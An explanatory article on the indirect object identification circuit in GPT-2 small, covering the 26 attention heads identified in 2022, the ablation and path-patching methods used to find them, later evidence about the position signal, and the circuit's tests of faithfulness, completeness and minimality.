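# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small and why it is incomplete

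## The task, the model and what it means to test a circuit

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small rates "Mary" far above "John" as the next word. Researchers call this behaviour indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, claimed that 26 of the model's attention heads produce most of this behaviour. Later tests cast doubt on how complete that account is. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the 26 heads on their own repeat nearly all of the model's right answers but only about 15% of its wrong ones.

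Research on the IOI circuit is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network runs by examining its internals. A circuit is a proposed set of the network's parts that carries out one behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, described the IOI circuit as the most studied circuit in any language model.

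### GPT-2 small

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Between input and output, the model holds a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the sum of the token's embedding and its position's embedding. Each of the 12 layers then adds the output of its attention heads, followed by the output of its MLP. Each of these terms stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative.

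An MLP transforms the information at each token separately, while an attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model's prediction comes from the vector at the last token, and "Mary" is twelve tokens before it, so at least one head has to move the name, or something derived from it, to the end. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for their circuit among the heads. Each layer has 12 heads, for a total of 144, and "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

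A head works with four learned matrices:

- At the receiving token, the first matrix produces a query vector.
- At that token and every token before it, the second produces a key vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give attention weights that add up to one.
- The third produces a value vector at each of those tokens, and the head sums the values in proportion to the weights.
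- The fourth, the output matrix, maps this sum back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at the receiving token.

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values and output matrix determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable, and the IOI experiments make use of this. A researcher can alter a head's query and watch its attention shift from one name to another, without changing what the head does with a name it attends to.

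### The task

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts. Each sentence first introduces two people, then repeats the name of one of them as the giver. In the example, the position of "Mary" is called IO (indirect object), the positions of the first and second "John" are S1 and S2 (S for subject), and the position of the final "to" is END.

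The names come in two orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the example has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer). "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order BABA. Using both orders prevents a model from scoring perfectly by repeating whichever name came first, which would work on ABBA prompts alone.

Success on the task means giving IO a higher score than S. The main measure is the logit difference,

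logit(IO) − logit(S) = log [P(IO) / P(S)],

which is positive whenever the model prefers the right name. Over 100,000 prompts Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. IO beat S on 99.3% of the prompts. The newer count by Zhang and colleagues agrees closely, with 884 errors in 100,000. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested GPT-2 small alongside five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed, and all six had accuracies between 98.9 and 99.8%.

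This doesn't mean that the model will write "Mary". The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, with the rest spread over "John" and every other word in the vocabulary. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write its most probable continuation on 300 IOI-style prompts, and it produced the right name 79.7% of the time. Success depended heavily on the object in the prompt, which should be irrelevant. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of 255 with the seven other objects. The paper wrongly presents the 79.7% as in line with Wang and colleagues, whose measure is unaffected by continuations such as "the" that Moghadasi and Ghaderi count as failures.

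The logit difference cancels out whatever raises both names equally, such as evidence that some name comes next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it for this reason, because it isolates the choice between Mary and John from the question of whether a name is due. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) adds that the logit difference picks up components that push against the right answer, which probability can overlook. The logit difference also splits into one contribution per component, because the residual stream is a sum and the model computes logits from its final state by a linear map. The split is approximate because there is a normalisation step just before the end.

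The price is that a circuit for IOI, so defined, owes no explanation of why GPT-2 small expects a name in the first place.

### From a circuit to a score

We can represent the model's computation as a graph M. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one is part of the input to the other. A circuit C is a subgraph of M thought to be responsible for a behaviour. In the IOI work, a node is a head at a particular token position, so the same head can be in the circuit at S2 but not at END.

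A subgraph cannot run by itself, because the components in it expect input from the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore define the circuit's output C(x) as follows. Run the whole model on the prompt x, but ablate everything outside C, meaning that each excluded node's output gives way to a value that carries no information about the task. Then read off the logits. The circuit's score is the average logit difference over IOI prompts,

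F(C) = E[ logit difference of C(X) on prompt X ],

and the full model's score on the same scale is F(M) = 3.56. A circuit is faithful if F(C) comes close to F(M), which is the first of three criteria that the authors set themselves.

"Everything outside C" here means only the attention heads outside C. Wang and colleagues left all MLPs, normalisation steps and embeddings running, so the circuit's 26 heads were tested with all twelve MLPs in place. The model needs those MLPs for the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP except the first, the mean logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model on average gave the wrong name the higher logit.

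F is also an average, so a circuit's errors on individual prompts can cancel out. Suppose the model gives a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts and a circuit gives 6 on one and 1 on the other. Both average 3.5, though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, warn of this kind of cancellation and mostly measure the gap between model and circuit on each prompt before averaging.

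Removing one head from an otherwise intact model tests whether the model needs that head, while removing everything except the circuit, as in C(x), tests whether the circuit is enough. The results can differ if, for example, two heads can each do a job alone. The model will then still work when either one is removed, and a circuit that contains just one of them will still pass the second test.

### What an ablation removes and what it leaves

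The output of a head at END on the Mary and John sentence could convey both that a name comes next and that the name is Mary. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, offers a useful way to write this down.

 

*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output on prompt x into μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to x. In the example, μ represents that a name comes next, and δ(x) represents that the name is "Mary". The three common ablations treat these two parts differently.

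| Ablation | Replacement value | Removed | Kept or inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | "a name comes next" and "Mary" | nothing |
| Mean | μ | "Mary" | "a name comes next" |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′), from another prompt x′ | "Mary" | "a name comes next", plus a name from x′ |

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, a value with no special meaning inside the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats this point, even though its main experiments use zero ablation. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, which zeroing the head removes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and chose mean ablation.

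Resample ablation has the opposite fault of inserting false information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by what the new value inserts. It may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what the intact components convey. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage, and call this optimal ablation. For the median component on IOI, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. They argue that the extra damage from the other three methods is all spoofing, so those methods overstate how much a typical component matters.

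The choice of ablation also changes what the test measures. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the components that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit can leave those components out.

### ABC prompts

Mean and resample ablation both use activations from other prompts. Ordinary IOI prompts would be a poor source because a name occurs twice in every one. If a head signals that repetition, its average output over those prompts includes the signal, so substituting the average doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is intact, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer. They averaged within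 each template separately because the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

Different replacement prompts would reveal different components. With values from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", an ablated head would point to John as the answer, and the experiment would show which components track the identity and position of the indirect object. It would miss any component that detects only that some name is repeated, because both sentences repeat a name. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing all the names when the aim is to find or confirm every relevant component, and ABC prompts do this.

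### Nodes, edges and paths

Ablating a node changes its output for every later component that reads it, which is often too coarse. A head might feed both the final logits and a later head, and a researcher may want to cut only one of those connections.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how with a network of two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum. Written out with a separate copy of the input for each route, the network computes

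f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Normally all four copies are the same prompt. Ablating the node f₀ means replacing both x₁ and x₃ with another prompt. Ablating only the edge from f₀ to f₁ means replacing x₃ but not x₁, so f₀ still reaches the output directly.

With a third block, f₂, edges and paths also differ. The edge from f₁ to f₂ carries the whole output of f₁, including what f₁ computed directly from the input. The path from the input through f₀, f₁ and f₂ includes only the part that came through f₀, and a path ablation can corrupt that part alone. Path ablation is the most exact of the three interventions, but the computation it needs grows fast because each added block doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks (an attention layer and an MLP in each of 12 layers), which makes more than 16 million paths, even without separating the heads or token positions.

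Wang and colleagues worked at two of these levels. They found the circuit with path patching, which replaces what one head sends to chosen receivers along routes that pass through no other head. This produced a diagram of specific connections between heads. However, they computed C(x) by ablating nodes, a mismatch that Miller and colleagues point out. Under node ablation, a head in the circuit receives the output of every earlier head in the circuit, whether or not the diagram connects them. A high F(C) is therefore better evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections between them.

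## The circuit published in 2022

In Wang and colleagues' account, the 26 heads carry out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The heads do this less directly than the list suggests. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the last token, where it causes the heads that copy names into the prediction to attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary". No head has to make a list of names or delete an entry from it for this to happen.

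Wang and colleagues found these stages in reverse order. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. At each stage they used path patching to find the heads, then studied attention patterns and ran smaller tests to work out what the heads do.

### Path patching

Path patching lets us measure how much head 9.9 contributes directly to the model's preference for "Mary". Unlike simply ablating the head, it prevents heads in layers 10 and 11 from changing their output in response.

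The method needs an IOI prompt, such as the Mary and John sentence, and an ABC prompt from the same template. It also needs a sender (here head 9.9 at END) and a receiver (here the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits). There are four forward passes, or runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt and store the same outputs.
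3. Run it on the IOI prompt again, but give the sender its output from the ABC prompt and hold every other head at its stored IOI output. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond to the change. Store the value that reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the IOI prompt a last time. Set the receiver to the value just stored, compute everything else as usual, and record the logit difference.

The change from the normal logit difference measures how much the model relies on the connection between sender and receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

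The receiver can also be the query, key or value input of a later head. The final run then lets everything after that head respond, so the logit difference reflects how the connection affects the model's answer. An effect through the query or key means the sender influences where the later head attends, and an effect through the value means it influences what that head copies.

The third run recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through MLPs. An arrow from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 8 can include computation by the MLPs in layers 3 to 7, and the circuit diagram doesn't show what those MLPs compute.

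### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased the difference, so these two normally push the output away from it.

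"Interpretability in the Wild" calls heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name mover heads, because they appear to attend to a name and copy it to the output. From the END position, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples).

That correlation comes from IOI prompts only, so the authors also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the model's internal state at a name token, just after the first MLP, and passed it through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head were attending to that token alone. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy score is the percentage of 1,000 cases that passed this check. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head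 scored below 20%.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name mover heads. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but their output lowers the model's score for the name they attend to. With the sign of their output reversed, they scored 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head.

The copy score is strong evidence that these five heads copy a name once they attend to it. It doesn't explain why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", since the same matrices would copy either name.

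### What steers the name movers

A name mover's attention depends on how well its query at END matches the keys at earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues expected the keys to matter little, because the IO name comes early in the sentence. GPT-2's structure supports this expectation, since the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" therefore contain no information from the second "John", so unlike the query at END, they can't reflect that John is the repeated name.

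*Interpretability in the Wild* therefore patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The paper calls these four the S-inhibition heads.

At END, the S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John". But their output changes with the position of S1, the first "John", which they do not directly attend to. Other heads must therefore write information about S1 at S2 before the S-inhibition heads read from it.

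### Where the model detects the repetition

To find those other heads, Wang and colleagues patched paths from heads at S2 to the values of the S-inhibition heads. Four heads had a significant effect, and they fall into two pairs with different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. In a test on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, both were among the three heads in the model that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier occurrence.

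Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, which is "went" in the example. This is the pattern of an induction head, a type of head already known from other work. Given text of the form A B ... A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's score as the next token. It finds B using information from a previous token head, which records at each token what the token before it was. In the example, a previous token head records at "went" that the token before it was "John", so the induction head at the second "John" can match "John" to this record and attend to "went".

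If this explanation is right, some previous token heads should affect the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "went". Path patching found two, 2.2 and 4.11. On the repeated random sequences, these two heads attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest induction scores, which measure attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They were also among the 20 heads that most raised the score of the correct next token.

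The S-inhibition heads use the output of these induction heads as a pointer to the first "John". This is unusual, because induction heads would normally help predict "went" after the second "John", which the task does not require. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes the pointer.

Head 5.1 is also an induction head but is absent from the circuit, perhaps because it responds weakly when only one token repeats. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in this case 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while 5.1 scored below 0.3. The score of 5.1 rose above 0.7 when two or more tokens in a row repeated. In an IOI prompt, the match at S2 is a single token, the name, which suits 5.5 much better.

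The circuit includes three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, on weaker evidence. They affect the S-inhibition heads' keys at S2, and so how much those heads attend to the second "John". "Interpretability in the Wild" labels 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. It attends to the first "John" but also to tokens in between, and it did not stand out on the random sequences. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are "fuzzy" induction heads. Head 5.8 attends to the token after S1 more than to any other except the start token, but that attention is still less than 0.1. The paper suggests that these three heads amplify the signal from the clearer ones.

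### The whole circuit on one sentence

The table follows the Mary and John sentence forwards, from the early heads to the prediction.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
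| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | avoid "John" and its first position |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | names, in varying proportions | mainly a name, if the name movers are missing |

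Apart from the late heads that write names, the whole circuit deals with "John". The duplicate token and induction heads bring information about the repetition to the second "John". The S-inhibition heads then move it to the end of the sentence (END), where it affects which name the name movers copy. "Mary" moves only once, when the name movers copy it from its own position to END.

The seven classes contain 26 heads, including eight backups found by removing the name movers. The circuit includes each head only at particular token positions, so it covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

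In an early workshop abstract, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads, also in seven classes. Their abstract in the programme of ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, still has that number. Neither abstract lists the heads or explains the later reduction to 26, so we can't tell from them which two were dropped. The total was partly a matter of judgement, because Wang and colleagues counted as backups the heads outside the other classes whose effect was above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

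### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers' attention away from the first "John" in two ways. They could write the name "John", which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, so that the name movers attend less to that name wherever it occurs. Or they could write the position of the first "John", which is called the position signal, so that the name movers attend less to that position whatever name is there.

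On an ordinary IOI prompt both signals favour "Mary", so their effects are impossible to tell apart. The authors separated them by running the model on the original sentence while replacing the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on a different sentence. They built these other sentences with three operations:

- Replacing both names with random ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, makes the token signal irrelevant to Mary and John but preserves the position signal.
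- Swapping the two names in the opening clause preserves the token signal, since John is still the repeated name, but inverts the position signal.
- Making Mary the giver, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", inverts both signals.

Combining these operations gives six datasets, including the original. "Interpretability in the Wild" used plain activation patching here and let all later heads respond, because late name-moving heads react to the output of earlier ones.

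They then summarised the results with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for an inverted signal. Suppose the signals come from the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, so S_tok = 1, but John now comes first, so S_pos = −1. The formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Both values are negative, so the model now prefers "John", even though its input sentence has not changed.

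| Names in the sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | S_pos | S_tok | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... John | 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob ... Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| John and Mary ... Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| John and Mary ... John | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice ... Bob | −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Mary and John ... Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 |

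The sign of the logit difference follows the position signal in every row. Inverting only the token signal halves the logit difference in favor of "Mary", while inverting only the position signal makes it favor "John". When both are inverted, the logit difference favors "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary".

Wang and colleagues put the formula's mean error at 7% of the normal logit difference. The measured value is higher than the formula's value in all six rows. Adding a constant of about 0.28 to the formula would remove roughly two thirds of the error. The constant would represent a small preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on either signal, perhaps because some information about the answer bypasses the S-inhibition heads.

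The position signal comes mostly from the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing the output of those heads with their output on sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore have another source. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", where the residual stream contains the embedding of "John", so they may copy the name from there.

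Later work uses the two signals to test new interpretability methods. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), treats them as separate variables and searches for the S-inhibition heads that carry each one.

### What the position signal encodes

"Position" here could mean the number of tokens from the start of the text, the distance between the two mentions of John, or John's place in the order of names. Wang and colleagues guessed that the signal is mainly a relative pointer, which encodes how far back S1 is from S2. To test this, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on sentences with a longer opening, which moves every name further from the start but keeps the distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

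This is good evidence that the position signal doesn't depend on absolute position, but it doesn't show whether the signal depends on distance or order. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause makes John the first name instead of the second, and it also puts the first "John" two tokens further from the second. Either change could invert the position signal. "Interpretability in the Wild" calls the question one of the most interesting directions for further work.

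Kissane and colleagues took it up in 2024 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to interpret each one by looking at the texts on which it is active. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the outputs of all 12 heads in the layer together. If z is that combined output, the autoencoder writes it as

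z = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + b + ε,

where each d is the direction of a feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the current text (zero for most features), b is a constant and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to capture.

They focused on layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads. They set each feature to zero in turn, and the logit difference fell notably for three of them. All three features were active on repeated words, but they differed in whether the earlier occurrence came before or after the word "and". This suggested that the position signal marks whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

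The researchers then tested the idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from a sentence that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name, so that neither the absolute positions nor the distance between the mentions matched. They preserved only the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0% and leaving them unchanged counts as 100%.

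A relative pointer should have failed this test, because the distance from S2 to S1 had changed. The result could still fit a signal for "second name in the sentence", with no special role for "and". To check, Kissane and colleagues replaced "and" with "alongside" in the original sentences and changed nothing else. Although this change was much smaller, only 43% of the logit difference remained.

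Together the two results are strong evidence against the 2022 guess, at least for the induction heads. Kissane and colleagues note that Ge and colleagues also separately found features related to "and" on this task. However, the 43% that survived suggests that "and" is not all that matters. The experiment also did not change the duplicate token heads' outputs, because those heads are in layers 0 and 3.

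The new interpretation is consistent with what the induction heads attend to. From the second "John", they attend to the token after the first "John". That token is "and" in "When John and Mary went to the store", but "went" in "When Mary and John went to the store". An induction head that copies some information about this token could therefore distinguish the two orders without measuring distance.

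All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the two names with "and", which also limits what the circuit explains. A signal tied to that word would work well on those sentences, but it is much narrower than a pointer that could locate a repeated name anywhere in a text.

### How a later head picks out a signal

The residual stream carries far more than these two signals. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied which part of it a head actually uses when it decides where to attend. They began with a head's query and key matrices, which combine into a single matrix that takes the states at two tokens and gives an attention score. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that matrix into 64 separate terms. For a name mover at END and the token "Mary", the score is then

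score = Σₖ (x_END · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_Mary),

where x_END and x_Mary are the states at the two tokens (each with an extra 1 added to handle constant terms), uₖ and vₖ are fixed directions for that head, and σₖ is the weight of the term. A term is large only if the state at END has a strong component along uₖ and the state at "Mary" has a strong component along vₖ.

Franco and Crovella ran the model on 256 IOI prompts and found that a few large positive terms usually accounted for the score, while the rest roughly cancelled out. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms mattered, and often only two or three. They treated the parts of the two states that lie along the directions of these terms as the signal, then checked which earlier heads had written to those directions.

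Franco and Crovella's method traces connections from a single run of the model, without ABC prompts or replaced activations. The earlier heads it identified generally included those expected from Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the traces showed redundant paths in more detail than previous studies had. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the main connections are a by-product of path patching. However, Franco and Crovella considered only attention heads, so their traces, like the 2022 circuit, leave out the MLPs.

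## What the authors' own tests showed

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit of 26 heads by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The circuit did fairly well on faithfulness and passed a lenient version of minimality, but it failed the hardest completeness test the authors tried.

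### Three criteria and a toy model

All three criteria use the score F, the mean logit difference over IOI prompts. For a set K of heads in the circuit C, C \ K is the circuit without those heads, and M \ K is the full model M without them.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K. This gap is the incompleteness score of K.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

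If K is empty, the completeness formula reduces to the faithfulness formula, so a complete circuit is always faithful. A faithful circuit may still be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues show with a toy model made of two separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂. An OR operation joins the chains, so the model succeeds if at least one of them works. Suppose success scores 3 and failure scores 0.

| Proposed circuit | K, removed from circuit and model | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
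|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ | all of C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | all of C₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who has found only C₁ will see a perfect faithfulness score and may stop looking. Removing C₁ from both the proposed circuit and the full model exposes the error, because the circuit is then empty while the model can still do the task using C₂.

The toy model also shows why the minimality formula needs a set K. If we remove one component v of C₁ from the correct circuit, which consists of C₁ and C₂, the score stays at 3 because C₂ still works, so v looks useless. But if we remove C₂ first, removing v lowers the score from 3 to 0.

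The authors doubt that training would produce an exact OR, with two perfectly redundant parts, but they point out that parts with different roles in general text may do the same job on a narrow set of prompts. They had seen something similar in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over.

### Faithfulness

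The circuit's score differs by 0.46 from the model's score of 3.56. Wang and colleagues describe this as the circuit achieving 87% of the model's performance, which puts the circuit's score, F(C), at about 3.10.

The paper's appendix implies a figure lower than 87%. It lists the circuit's score as heads are removed, and the score before any removal is 2.62, or 74% of the model's. The authors don't comment on the difference, which makes the 87% figure less certain. The difference could come from a different sample of prompts or an earlier version of the code.

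### Completeness

A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and scoring each one means running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only some of them. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads (all the name movers, for example), and ran a greedy search for subsets with a large gap between the circuit and the model.

The random subsets and the whole classes gave gaps that the authors described as small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09.

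That gap is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The faithfulness result is coincidentally also 87%, but it is the share of the model's score that the circuit reproduces with nothing removed, so a high figure there means close agreement. Here, a high figure means that the circuit and the model differ widely once the worst subset of heads is removed. A gap of this size would arise, for example, if the model still scored 3.1 without those heads and the circuit scored zero.

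The appendix also lets us look more closely at the classes. It gives the circuit's score after the removal of each of six classes:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Circuit's score |
|---|---|
| none | 2.62 |
| both negative name movers | 4.07 |
| all three name movers | 2.11 |
| both previous token heads | 1.31 |
| all four induction heads | 0.97 |
| all three duplicate token heads | 0.60 |
| all four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

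We can also estimate the full model's score without the name movers. A 5% fall from 3.56 leaves about 3.4, while the circuit without them scores 2.11, a gap of about 1.3, which is hard to call small. The two scores may come from different samples, and much of the gap was there before the removal, since the circuit's starting score in the appendix is 2.62. Still, the removal lowered the circuit's score by about 0.5 and the model's by only about 0.2, so the circuit seems to compensate less well than the model, even with eight backup heads included.

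### The greedy search

The search starts with K empty and adds one head at a time. At each step it draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random, tries removing each, and adds to K the one with the largest effect. Because the draws are random, different runs can produce different sets. Wang and colleagues ran this procedure ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run.

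It is unclear what "largest effect" meant in practice. According to the main text, the search maximised the incompleteness score, which compares the circuit with the model. The pseudocode in the appendix instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without comparing the circuit with the model. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a search that maximised the incompleteness score might have found subsets with larger gaps. Either way, 3.09 is a lower bound on the largest gap, because the search tried a tiny fraction of the 67 million subsets.

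One of the sets it found contains two of the three name movers (9.9 and 9.6), two of the four induction heads (5.8 and 5.5) and one of the two previous token heads (2.2). Another contains only four heads: 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11.

Mixed sets like these are hard to interpret. If we removed all the name movers and found a large gap, we would know to look for heads outside the circuit that copy names. Removing heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2 instead weakens several steps of the algorithm without fully disabling any. The model might do better than the circuit because it has other heads that copy names, other heads that detect repetition, or many small contributions that add up. We can't tell which from the gap alone, and Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

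Each of the four sets they list contains at least one previous token head and at least one induction head, which together form one of the circuit's two routes for detecting that "John" is a repeat. This could mean that GPT-2 small has ways to detect the repetition beyond those in the 26 heads. But the evidence is weak, because heads 5.5 and 4.11 also have large effects on the circuit's own score, so a search that followed the pseudocode would tend to choose them anyway.

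Unsurprisingly, the ten random subsets missed the problem. A random subset of the circuit's 26 heads contains 13 on average, while the four listed sets contain between four and seven. Only about 1.4% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer. Removing half the circuit probably damages both the circuit and the model so much that their performance differs little.

### A smaller circuit for comparison

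Wang and colleagues compared these results with those of a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, half as many as in the full circuit. It includes the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, both previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, but no backup or negative name movers.

The naive circuit's score differs from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. By this measure the smaller circuit is better, though the authors call the two comparable. Its omissions probably cancel out. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference (from 2.62 to 4.07 in the full circuit), while leaving out helpful heads lowers it. Faithfulness measures only the total, so a circuit can score well while missing both helpful and harmful heads if their effects offset each other.

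The full circuit was more complete than the naive circuit in the easier tests. When the authors removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model often scored much higher than the naive circuit, which showed that the naive circuit was missing parts. But under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large gaps. The 13 extra heads in the full circuit therefore helped with ordinary removals but did little or nothing for the worst cases.

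This comparison is one of the most useful results in the paper because faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit to the 13-head one.

### Minimality

For most heads, Wang and colleagues chose K to be the other heads in the same class. To test S-inhibition head 8.10, for example, they removed the other three S-inhibition heads, which left the circuit with a score of 1.01. Removing 8.10 as well lowered the score to 0.24. This drop of 0.77 is 22% of the model's normal logit difference.

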